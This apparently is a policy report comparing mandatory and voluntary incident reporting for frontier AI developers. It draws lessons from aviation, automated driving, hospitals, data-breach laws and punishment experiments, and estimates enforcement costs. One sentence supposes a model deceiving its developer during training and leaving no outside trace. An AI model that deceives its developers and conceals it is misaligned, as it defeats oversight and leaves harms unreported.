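If the regulator catches only one concealed violation in a hundred, a company that conceals a violation faces an average penalty of 1 when the fine is 100, so it won't report if reporting means paying 9.9. The regulator could charge less than 1 for reported violations, but that would hardly deter them. To restore the original incentive, it would have to raise the fine for concealment to 1,000. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the highest possible fine depends on what the violator can pay. For large AI developers, the law sets a lower limit. Even New York's $3 million maximum for repeated violations is small compared with their revenue.

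Companies can also judge their own chances of being caught better than the regulator. A developer may know that an incident left no trace outside its own servers, or that the victim's website filed the evidence as spam, as happened in Philadelphia. Kaplow and Shavell give this as one reason some violators don't report. They also note that the discount may be too small, and that companies may underestimate the penalty or not realise they have committed a violation.

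Tougher penalties can even reduce disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, modelled a seller who must pay damages if caught hiding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often when the damages rise or when buyers are more likely to detect the concealment, plausibly because buyers pay more for an asset if they may later collect damages, which makes silence more profitable. This effect matters less when the victims of an AI incident are not customers.

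#### When a report leads to a lawsuit

Suppose the victim will sue once the violation becomes known, and the lawsuit will cost the company 50. With a one-in-ten chance of being caught, concealment costs 0.1 × (100 + 50) = 15 on average. Reporting costs 59.9, which is a fine of 9.9 plus the lawsuit. Even if the regulator forgives the whole fine, reporting costs 50 and the company stays silent. To make reporting less expensive than concealment, the regulator would have to forgive the fine for reporting and raise the fine for concealment above 450. If the fine for concealment stays at 100, a full amnesty works only if the lawsuit costs less than about 11.

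A safe harbour could reduce how much lawsuits cost a company. But if it stops victims from suing, they lose compensation and the company has less reason to prevent the next incident.

### Why lawyers may discourage an investigation

Fear of lawsuits can also stop a company from finding out why an incident happened. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write that insurers and their clients sometimes prefer to use lawyers rather than safety engineers to limit liability. Companies then bury technical findings that could be evidence of negligence, and nobody else learns from them. The evidence comes from cyber insurance. Trout and colleagues see no reason why AI should be different, but they don't show that AI developers already behave this way.

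Negligence law makes a company pay only if it was careless. If an investigation finds that engineers ignored a warning from a monitoring system, the finding could help other developers avoid the same mistake, but it could also help the victim win in court. Polinsky and Shavell's analysis of negligence leaves out this problem because it assumes that courts set the right standard of care and that companies meet it, so nobody is ever found liable. Real courts must use documents and testimony to work out how careful a company was, which gives the company a reason not to create the documents.

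Trout and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents, together with a voluntary, anonymised database like the one NASA runs for aviation. They also want governments to change liability law and the rules on which documents a company must hand over in court, so that companies don't gain by hiding or destroying incident data. The authors include insurers, who would benefit from better data and more predictable lawsuits. Victims might find it harder to prove their case if courts could not see internal investigations.

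Strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful, would avoid part of this conflict. A finding that engineers ignored a warning would matter less, because the victim would not need to prove carelessness. In Polinsky and Shavell's basic model, mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect under strict liability, since customers know they will be compensated and no longer care about the risk. A company might even volunteer a warning to avoid paying for harm that the warning could prevent.

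However, for strict liability to work, victims must know whom to sue and the company must be able to pay. Philadelphia's police did not know whom to sue until Anthropic contacted them. A developer that expects a victim never to trace the harm has little to fear from strict liability, and a catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns.

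## What happened in industries that made reporting compulsory?

Compulsory reporting usually led to more reports, and for data breaches it seems to have reduced harm slightly. It achieved much less where only the people responsible knew something had gone wrong. Danish air traffic controllers filed far more reports after a 2001 law required them to and promised not to punish them. In a national sample of American hospitals, staff recorded only about one in seven of the events that harmed patients, although every hospital had a reporting system.

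As with the incidents AI companies publish, a rise in reports doesn't show whether an industry has become safer. The most useful studies therefore compare the reports with an independent record, such as patients' files or complaints of identity theft.

### A voluntary system beside a duty to report accidents

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. Their airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). OpenAI missed a similar warning before the attack on Hugging Face.

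After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, agreed to pay for a reporting system but asked NASA to run it. NASA can't fine pilots or suspend their licences. Since April 1976, its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has taken voluntary reports from anyone, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

Pilots also get something in return. NASA ASRS's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out the conditions under which the FAA waives a fine or suspension for someone who has broken a rule:

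- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

NASA returns the part of the form with the reporter's name and destroys the original report. The pilot can use the returned strip to prove they reported in time and claim the waiver, without NASA keeping a record of who wrote each report. In terms of the five-developer example, the waiver is a private gain that can outweigh the trouble of reporting.

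The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000. Its staff have sent over 8,150 alerts to organisations that could fix a problem, about one for every 280 reports. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway.

NASA ASRS calls the number of accidents this has prevented "unknowable". The number of reports also varies with the amount of flying. It fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, so the drop doesn't show how safe the remaining flights were.

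Aviation's voluntary reporting system supplements compulsory reporting, so it does not show that the industry can do without compulsion. American operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, immediately after an accident or certain serious incidents. The voluntary system covers lesser events that the authorities might otherwise never hear about.

The same model did badly on the railways. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for rail, but Wei and Heim note that only 23 of about 800 American railroads took part, and some of those withdrew because they thought it ineffective. A pilot can report to NASA without the airline's agreement, but a railroad has to sign an agreement before its employees can use the rail system, and most railroads never did.

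Voluntary reporting works best when an event is obvious and nobody is to blame. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, although the FAA doesn't require anyone to report them. A bird strike often leaves a carcass or a dent that several people may find. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%.

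### Denmark's law of 2001

Denmark changed from voluntary to compulsory reporting, so its figures allow a more direct comparison of the two. In 1997, the Danish aviation authority had to reveal the contents of pilots' reports under the freedom of information law. According to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), airlines protested, the accident investigators stopped giving the authority extra information, and by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level.

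Something similar happened in the Netherlands. In 1998, an airliner at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport abandoned its take-off in poor visibility when the pilots saw another aircraft being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three air traffic controllers to court. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Moxon reported in *Flight International* that Dutch controllers filed 50% fewer reports afterwards.

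Danish controllers had the same fear. By 2000, some were not reporting losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. According to GAIN Working Group E, an international aviation safety group, the chairman of the controllers' association explained the problem on prime-time television, and a parliamentary committee asked to hear more. Parliament unanimously passed a new law in 2001.

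The law required pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports to report, and made failing to report an offence. It also stopped the authorities from disclosing the reports and made breaching their confidentiality an offence. Anyone who reported within 72 hours was protected from prosecution and discipline, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse.

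The immunity also gave people a reason to report before anyone else exposed them. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that a pilot's report of a controller's mistake could incriminate the controller only if the controller had not reported it too. Two aircraft and a controller are often involved in the same event, so anyone who stayed silent risked being reported by someone else.

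In the first year, Danish air traffic controllers filed 980 reports, up from 15 the year before. This 65-fold increase is misleading because the new law made many more kinds of event reportable, including minor departures from procedure and equipment failures. Reports of losses of separation roughly tripled, from 15 to between 40 and 50. This is probably the fairer comparison, since actual losses of separation are unlikely to have tripled in a year.

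Pilots' reports rose too, by more than 75%, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper that Denmark presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. The increase lasted, and reports averaged about 3,700 a year up to March 2007.

The duty to report, the secrecy and the immunity took effect together, so we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed. The earlier falls in reporting suggest that protection mattered a good deal. Danish reports halved after the authority lost the power to keep them secret, and Dutch reports halved after a prosecution. Neither fall followed the repeal of a duty to report.

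New Zealand's rules made aviation reporting compulsory and generally barred the aviation authority from using the reports to prosecute people, but carelessness was still an offence under the country's aviation law. GAIN Working Group E reports that, according to the authority, this offence made many people hesitate to report.

Danish officials also acted on the reports. Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, set up a department with six investigators and recording specialists. They replied to each reporter, finished their investigations within ten weeks, and briefed all controllers twice a year. Reports of aircraft or vehicles entering runways by mistake led to a national campaign in 2002. According to Christensen, analysis showed that the problem mainly involved leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights.

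Christensen's annual counts of these runway incursions in private aviation from 2002 to 2006 range from 9 to 52, and he describes a gradual improvement. These counts are better evidence of a safety benefit than a total count of reports, but they are still weak evidence, because a fall could mean fewer incursions or fewer reports of them, and there is no comparison with another country.

### The same duty across Europe

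A 2003 directive required European Union members to set up mandatory reporting systems for civil aviation. Countries applied it differently, and many people still feared the consequences of reporting. Regulation 376/2014, which took effect in November 2015, replaced the directive with common lists of reportable events, a 72-hour deadline and stronger protection for reporters. Because reporting was already mandatory, the regulation's results are better evidence about redesigning a mandatory system than about making reporting compulsory.

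Reports sent to the EU's central database rose by about 45%, from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019. More flights would have produced some of that increase anyway, so the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) compared the actual figures with a forecast based on air traffic and earlier trends. It found that the number of reports had risen well above the forecast and that the reports were about 10% more complete.

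The forecast depends on the assumption that the old trends would have continued. The Commission was also judging its own law. Even so, it concluded only that the extra reporting might have helped to reduce accidents, but that nobody could be certain.

Some countries did little to put the protections into practice. Eleven failed to designate the body that was supposed to protect reporters, and only 4 of 31 industry participants at a workshop knew of such a body in their country. Removing names didn't always protect reporters either, because colleagues in a small organisation could often work out who had written a report.

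A large increase in reports can also overwhelm the people who have to read them. National authorities told the Commission that collecting and processing reports left little time to analyse them. Of 25 industry representatives asked, 23 said it was unclear what happened to their reports after they sent them.

### Automated driving and the Cruise case

Automated driving is the closest of these cases to frontier AI because a few competing companies operate fast-changing software among the public and hold much of the evidence about failures in their own logs. In 2020, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked companies to share information about their test programmes voluntarily. In June 2021, it issued a Standing General Order that made crash reporting compulsory for more than 100 companies. It used its existing powers to investigate vehicle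 defects, so Congress did not need to pass a new law.

The order covered vehicles that drive themselves and vehicles with advanced driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which a human driver must supervise. A company had to report a crash if the system had been in use within 30 seconds of it. The company had one day to report a serious crash after learning of it, such as one that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or set off an airbag. Companies operating self-driving vehicles also had to report minor crashes every month. Penalties could reach about $23,000 a day, with a cap of about $115 million for a related series of violations.

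#### What the crash reports could show

The first figures, published in June 2022, covered about ten months. Companies reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, including 273 with Teslas and 90 with Hondas. They also reported 130 crashes involving self-driving vehicles, 62 of them Waymo's.

The order didn't require companies to report how many miles their cars had driven with the systems switched on, so nobody could work out a crash rate or conclude from the figures that Teslas were three times as dangerous as Hondas. Tesla looked worse partly because it learned about more of its crashes, like the AI company with better monitoring in the earlier example. Its cars send crash data to the company automatically, while Honda relied heavily on reports from customers.

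Even Tesla did not receive data on every crash involving its cars. When NHTSA closed a large investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it noted that the company mostly received data from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. Airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. A damaged antenna or a poor mobile connection could also stop the data from arriving.

Crash reports are more useful when a company also publishes its mileage. Waymo does, and its researchers have used crash reports and about 57 million driverless miles to estimate that its vehicles have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on comparable roads. The estimate is the company's own, but outsiders can check much of the data. The public has no similar measure of how much AI agents do between incidents.

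NHTSA has used the crash reports to open investigations, some of which have ended in recalls. That is a plausible benefit, but nobody seems to have shown that the reporting order itself reduced crashes. Its effect is hard to isolate because it applied to every company at once, which left no comparison group, and the vehicles' software kept changing.

#### An incomplete report

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA, but its first reports left out the dragging.

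California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented safety information. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for its incomplete reports. It also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and a California regulator separately fined it $112,500. The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a tiny sum compared with the billions General Motors had invested. Losing the permits did Cruise much more harm. It never resumed its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

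The reporting duty let the government punish Cruise for leaving the dragging out of its report. But Cruise had little chance of keeping the dragging secret, because rescuers had attended the scene and the vehicle had recorded video. If an AI developer leaves a detail out of a report about its own training run, there may be no witnesses or video to reveal it.

Late reporting remained a problem after the Cruise case. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because the company had reported many crashes months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

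#### The 2025 amendment

The government loosened the order in 2025 to reduce paperwork. From that June, companies had five days instead of one to report a serious crash. They no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash if the only reason for reporting it was that a vehicle had been towed away. They had to report minor crashes of self-driving vehicles only if the crash was likely to have caused more than $1,000 of damage.

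The changes spared companies some reports of little value, but they also made counts from before and after June 2025 hard to compare, so a drop in reports would not show that vehicles became safer. An AI regulator that revises its definition of an incident every few years will have the same problem.

### Harm that hospitals did not record

Medicine is the clearest example of how little a reporting duty may achieve by itself. For a study published in 2012, the inspector general of the US health department had doctors review the files of patients insured by Medicare, the federal scheme that mainly covers older Americans, and identify events in which care had harmed a patient. Investigators then asked the hospitals which of these events were in their incident reporting systems, and an estimated 14% were.

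Staff had not recognised 62% of the unreported events as reportable, presumably because many nurses and doctors saw an infection or a bad reaction to a drug as an ordinary complication. Another 25% were of a kind that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time. Fear does not seem to have been the main reason for not reporting.

The inspector general also examined reporting to state governments, many of which require hospitals to report serious harm. Of every 100 harmful events in the country, about 60 happened in states with a reporting system. Only 12 of those met the state's narrow definition of a reportable event, and hospitals reported just one of the 12.

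A 2025 study by the same office found that hospitals still failed to capture about half of the harmful events among Medicare patients in October 2018. That is better than the 86% missed in the earlier study, but differences between the studies make the size of the improvement uncertain.

US law has shielded some hospital safety reports from use in lawsuits since 2005. But even with legal protection, a nurse won't report an event that she doesn't recognise as reportable. Denmark introduced a compulsory, non-punitive reporting system for its hospitals in 2004, based on much the same principles as its aviation law. Researchers who later examined part of the system found shortcomings in feedback and learning.

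Dixon and Frase (2024) found in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare.

#### Reactions to medicines

Adverse drug reactions are also underreported. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found a median estimate of 94% of reactions going unreported. For studies of particular serious reactions, the median was still 85%. Sweden is among the countries that require doctors to report serious reactions, yet a 2004 study of Swedish hospitals estimated that 86% went unreported.

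Manufacturers have a stronger duty, since a regulator can inspect their records and take action against their products. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers, who are required to report, submit 90% of the reports in the main US database for drugs and medical devices. But manufacturers can report only what doctors and patients tell them. In a European survey that Wei and Heim also cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. People harmed by an AI product may likewise complain to the company that sold it, and the developer of the underlying model may never hear about it.

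### Laws that make companies warn their customers

Data-breach laws offer better evidence that a reporting duty can reduce harm. In 2003, California became the first American state to require companies to tell people when a breach exposed their personal data, and other states followed at different times. In a 2011 study, Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared identity-theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009 in states that had adopted a law and states that had not yet done so. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average.

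A warning lets customers watch their accounts or block new credit in their name, and the embarrassment of sending it gives companies a reason to protect data better. The study could not easily separate the two effects. It also relied on complaints, which cover only some thefts and often don't reveal how the thief got the data. If national companies warned all their customers because of California's law, other states would have looked more like California, so the study may have understated the effect.

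Some states also require companies to notify the attorney general. A 2023 study by Kesari found that this requirement reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because it deterred companies from careless practices. Early versions of some laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had stolen the key along with the data. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

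Unlike the Danish model, these laws don't protect the company that reports, and they seem to work partly because reporting is unpleasant. That makes sense when the report is mainly meant to warn victims, who can protect themselves even if the company never explains why the breach happened. Aviation authorities wanted candid accounts of people's own mistakes, which are much harder to compel.

### A voluntary programme in the chemical industry

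The chemical industry tried a voluntary approach. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. A few years later, the American industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of safety and pollution codes that its members had to adopt. In its early years, the programme had no outside inspection and no explicit penalty for members that ignored the codes.

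In a study published in 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members over several years, adjusting for differences such as size. Members improved no faster than non-members, and by some measures more slowly. Companies that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to join. Membership may have helped them look responsible without having to change much.

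King and Lenox could make this comparison only because a 1986 law required plants to report their toxic emissions to the government every year. Without that data, the industry could have kept calling its voluntary programme a success, and nobody could have checked. The data do have weaknesses, since companies estimate many of the figures themselves.

Later research on Responsible Care is more mixed. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found in 2013 that members' plants had raised their pollution compared with similar plants owned by non-members, but another of their studies found that membership was associated with considerably fewer accidents. An explosion destroys a company's own plant and may kill its own staff, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on others. A voluntary programme may therefore do more to reduce harms that companies already have good reason to avoid.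 If so, AI developers will probably cooperate more readily on flaws that break their products than on harm to strangers.

### What separated the cases that worked

The differences depended in large part on whether anyone besides the person reporting could notice the event, whether that person could report it safely, and whether anyone used the reports.

| Case | Could others notice the event? | Was the reporter protected? | Did anyone use the reports? |
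|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation system | Sometimes | Yes, for inadvertent violations | Yes, NASA sends alerts to those who can act |
| Danish aviation | Often, because several people were involved | Yes, within 72 hours | Yes, with investigators and regular feedback |
| Automated driving | Usually, for serious crashes | Little | Yes, in investigations and recalls |
| American hospitals | Often not | Partly | Unevenly |
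| Data breaches | Sometimes | No | Yes, by customers and attorneys general |
| Frontier AI in late 2026 | Often not | Partly, through confidentiality | Too early to tell |

No case proves that any one condition was decisive, and a condition can matter more for one purpose than for another. Data-breach laws, for instance, did without protection. But the experience of hospitals strongly suggests that a duty to report is unreliable when events are hard to recognise.

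On this first condition, frontier AI looks more like a hospital than an airport. Neither Philadelphia's police nor Services Australia noticed anything until the developer told them. A model that deceives its developer during training may leave no trace visible to outsiders. Staff may also mistake odd behaviour for an ordinary bug, as nurses mistook harm for an ordinary complication.

AI developers have one advantage over hospitals in that they can keep complete records of what their models did and search them later. Anthropic's search of its old transcripts was in some ways like the inspector general's review of patients' files, but the inspector general's doctors worked for the government, while Anthropic searched its own records and chose what to look for.

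AI reporters also have less protection than Danish controllers. California and New York keep incident reports confidential, but neither gives developers who report immunity from lawsuits or prosecution. The protection in aviation covers individuals, who rarely gain from a mistake. A company can profit from releasing a model too quickly, so immunity would weaken an AI developer's incentive to be careful more than it weakens a controller's.

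Another obstacle to copying American aviation, according to Wei and Heim, is that the FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes with trade unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. Removing names from reports would also protect frontier developers less than it protects pilots, because there are so few developers.

The biggest uncertainty is whether anyone will use the reports well. Naviair had trained investigators, most of whom still worked as controllers, and a legal right to know what had happened. New York's office has not yet received a report. The European authorities had decades of experience with aviation and still struggled to analyse all the reports they received.

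## Can the costs of enforcement cancel the gain?

Enforcement costs can cancel the gain if most developers would have reported anyway, or if their reports become less useful once the law requires them. If few would volunteer, the benefits of mandatory reporting can exceed its costs even when the regulator is expensive and the reports are mediocre. Mandatory testing also delays deployment, which may cost far more than the regulator's budget.

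### The break-even point

In the five-developer example, a report costs the developer that files it 10 and brings the group 30, so it adds 20 overall. Four volunteers add 80, and compelling the fifth developer raises the total to 100. If enforcing the duty costs more than 20 in total, the group would be better off without the duty. Enforcement costs cover inspectors, lawyers, court time and forms. Fines don't count, because they move money from a developer to the state without using it up.

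A duty may also make reports less candid, as fear of punishment did in aviation. Suppose a compelled report is worth 80% as much as a voluntary one, or 24 instead of 30. Each report then adds a net 14, and five of them add 70. Four volunteers would have added 80, so the duty does worse than voluntary reporting even if enforcement is free. Two volunteers would have added only 40, so in that case the duty does better as long as enforcement costs less than 30.

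Let *n* be the number of developers, *v* the number that would volunteer, *b* the total benefit of a voluntary report and *c* its cost. Let *q* be the value of a compelled report as a share of a voluntary one, and *E* the total cost of enforcement. The duty does better if

*E* < *n*(*qb* − *c*) − *v*(*b* − *c*).

The table shows the highest enforcement cost at which the duty is still worthwhile in the example. Where the number is negative, the duty is not worthwhile even if enforcement is free.

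| Developers that would volunteer | Compelled reports worth 100% | Worth 80% | Worth 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 40 |
| 1 | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| 3 | 40 | 10 | −20 |
| 4 | 20 | −10 | −40 |

The formula may be too pessimistic in assuming that a duty makes every report worse, including those that volunteers would have written. If the four volunteers stay as candid as before and only the fifth developer writes a poor report, the duty adds 14, so it is worthwhile as long as enforcement costs less than that.

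Counting the benefit to outsiders doesn't always strengthen the case for compulsion. Suppose each voluntary report also saves hospitals, agencies and the public 50, so that its total benefit is 80. With two volunteers and compelled reports worth 80% as much, the limit on enforcement costs rises from 30 to 130. With four volunteers, the duty still produces a net loss of 10, because each poorer report also benefits outsiders less.

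### What experiments on punishment found

Laboratory games can measure both how much punishment increases cooperation and how much it costs. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) had 112 students play in groups of four for real money. In each round, every player received 20 tokens to keep or contribute. Each contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so the group got 1.6 but the contributor got back only 0.4. They played ten rounds without punishment and ten in which they could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Some stayed in the same group throughout, while others joined a new random group each round.

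| Average contribution, out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Earnings took longer to improve. In the first round, groups that could punish earned roughly 40% less than groups that couldn't. Fixed groups earned more with punishment than without it from the fourth round, and changing groups only from the ninth. By the last round, the advantage was about 20% for fixed groups and 10% for changing groups. Players had to punish often at first to make the threat believable, and needed to do so less once people contributed.

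Simon Gächter and colleagues therefore tried a longer game, according to the University of Nottingham press release *The benefits of punishment* (2008). Groups of three played either 10 or 50 rounds, and a player could spend one unit of money to reduce another player's money by three. Punishment was moderately harmful in the short games and highly beneficial in the long ones, where the threat alone was usually enough.

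The payoffs help explain this result. Each contributed token raised the group's total earnings by half a unit, and each act of punishment lowered them by four, one from the punisher and three from the target. An act of punishment therefore had to lead to eight extra contributed tokens to break even, and there was more time for that in fifty rounds than in ten.

The long-run gain is not assured. Engelmann and Nikiforakis note that earnings under punishment tend to rise as cooperation spreads, but when they let players take revenge on their punishers, groups did no better over time than groups without punishment. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) suggest that if punishment weakens people so much that they have less to contribute later, its early damage could outweigh any later benefit. A fine of $1 million would hardly weaken a large AI developer, but suspending its main product for months might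 leave it with less money for safety work.

#### Punishing those who contribute

Players sometimes punish the wrong people. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same ten-round game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. In every city, some players punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more. Revenge is a likely reason, since punished players could guess that high contributors had punished them.

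In Boston, the average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens without punishment to 18.0 with it. In Athens, it was 6.4 without punishment and 5.7 with it. Punishment made no statistically clear difference to cooperation in five of the 16 cities. Students punished contributors more in countries where the rule of law was weaker. Herrmann and colleagues see the damage as one more reason modern states take over punishment from private individuals.

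A regulator can make a similar mistake if it mainly investigates the companies that report. OpenAI disclosed a break-in itself and then faced talk of criminal charges over it in Australia, while a developer that never searches its old logs attracts no such attention.

#### The largest experiment

Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, tested 360 versions of a public goods game on 7,100 people. They varied 14 features at once, including group size, the number of rounds and whether players could talk. They paired each version that allowed punishment with an otherwise identical one that did not.

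In the first 320 versions, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. But it lowered welfare from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 means nobody contributes and 1 means everybody contributes everything. In the other 40 versions, which the researchers repeated several times each, welfare fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a drop that chance might explain.

The averages cover a wide range of results. In the repeated versions, the effect of punishment on welfare ranged from a 44% cut to a 29% increase, depending on the setting. Whether players could communicate best predicted whether punishment would help or hurt, and it also affected how much a longer game helped. People contributed almost three-quarters of their tokens without any threat, so punishment could add little on average, much as in the case of the four volunteers.

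Applying these results to AI requires some caution. In the games, whatever a punished player loses disappears, whereas a state can spend the fines it collects, so the experiments overstate the cost of enforcement in that respect. But players in Fehr and Gächter's games could see, for free, exactly what each of the others had contributed. A regulator has to pay people to look for incidents that a developer concealed, and may never find them.

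### Who pays to punish?

Suppose four of five developers report and want to make the fifth report too. Investigating it and taking it to court would cost 8, and its report would be worth 6 to each of the four. A developer that does this alone therefore loses 2, while the other three gain 6 each without contributing. The four together would gain 16, but each prefers to let another do it.

Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem. A company may submit all its own reports and still free-ride by leaving others to punish the companies that don't. In the simulations by Hauert and colleagues, the players who contributed but never fined anyone were free-riding in this way.

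Anger can overcome the problem among people. Players in Fehr and Gächter's experiment paid to punish free riders even in the last round, when they had nothing to gain. An AI company's board is less likely to approve a lawsuit out of anger, and competition law may stop several companies from acting jointly against a rival.

A regulator funded by taxes or compulsory fees removes the choice. If the state charges each of the five developers 1.6 to raise the 8 it needs, the four that already report gain 4.4 each from the fifth one's report. The fifth loses 5.6, which is its fee plus the net cost of reporting. New York will fund its office roughly this way, while California pays for enforcement out of general state revenue.

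But public funding only moves the problem to the legislature. An ordinary taxpayer gains too little from better enforcement to campaign for it, while a developer that dislikes a rule may gain a lot from keeping the regulator small. States can also free-ride on each other. If California makes developers report incidents and the developers fix their models everywhere, people in Texas benefit without paying for inspectors.

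### What governments expect to spend

California's official cost estimates are small by the standards of the AI industry. In August 2025, the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year. The estimate was for an earlier version of the bill, under which the department would have received the incident reports and summaries of compulsory audits.

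The legislature then dropped the audits and gave the reports to the Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis, put that office's costs in the "low millions of dollars annually", depending mostly on staffing, with possibly significant upfront spending on computer systems. The Department of Justice might need at least a few hundred thousand dollars more a year if it hired people to bring cases. Court time costs the state about another $1,000 an hour.

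If one unit in the five-developer example is again worth $100,000, a report adds $2 million. An office that costs $3 million a year would then need to bring in at least two reports a year that developers would not have made voluntarily. SB 53 defines incidents so narrowly that some years may have no reports. A wider definition would raise the office's costs, but probably by a smaller proportion than the number of useful reports, because the office needs a secure system and some expert staff however many reports it receives.

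Testing requires more people and computing power than reading reports. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and calls for at least $100 million a year. Sexton argues for mandatory testing, but the America First Policy Institute, on the other side of American politics, has asked for the same amount. UK AISI has reported a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

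If five developers each submitted six models a year, CAISI's $15 million would allow $500,000 per test, with nothing left for research or developing new tests. A budget of $100 million would allow about $3.3 million per test. An underfunded tester has to examine fewer models, examine them less thoroughly, or keep developers waiting.

### What developers spend

The large developers already do much of what the state laws require. Anthropic wrote to the California legislature that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies followed. Anthropic supported the bill and had reason to make compliance sound easy, but its competitors do publish safety frameworks and documents about their models. The break-even calculation counts only the extra cost, which for these companies may be mainly lawyers' time and the quarterly summaries for the state.

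A second state law can add less compliance work than the first. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that New York and California require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. A developer can largely reuse the same documents, though it must still answer to two offices and meet two sets of deadlines.

Three lobby groups (the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet) opposed SB 53 unless the legislature amended it. They called a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes before any penalty. They also objected that companies may not know all the facts of an incident within 15 days. That objection is weak if a developer can send a short report first and amend it later. A 60-day grace period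 might be sensible for a missing signature, but it would largely defeat the purpose of a deadline for urgent warnings.

The best-known official cost figures for the EU's AI Act concern high-risk systems. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that the rules would add about €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a system worth €170,000, and that checking compliance might add another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs are between 5% and 9% of the system's value.

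The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, published a much more alarming estimate the same year. It claimed that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and could cost a small company with a high-risk system up to €400,000. Researchers who worked on the study behind the Commission's figures replied that such claims overstated the costs, partly because many companies already do some of the required work.

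Neither estimate is very informative about frontier developers. The EU added its rules for general-purpose models after 2021, and evaluating such a model for biological or cyber risks is different work from documenting software that sorts job applications.

### What a delay costs

The American AI Security Act would let the NSA hold a new model for 30 days, or 60 with an extension. If a model would earn its developer $1 billion a year in profit, and the sales missed during the hold were never recovered, a 30-day hold would cost the developer about $82 million and a 60-day hold about $164 million. Either sum is far more than CAISI's annual budget.

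The loss is much smaller if customers buy later instead of not buying at all. At an interest rate of 10%, postponing $1 billion of profit by 60 days costs about $16 million. Frontier models go out of date within months, so the actual loss is probably closer to the higher figures, unless the successor is also delayed.

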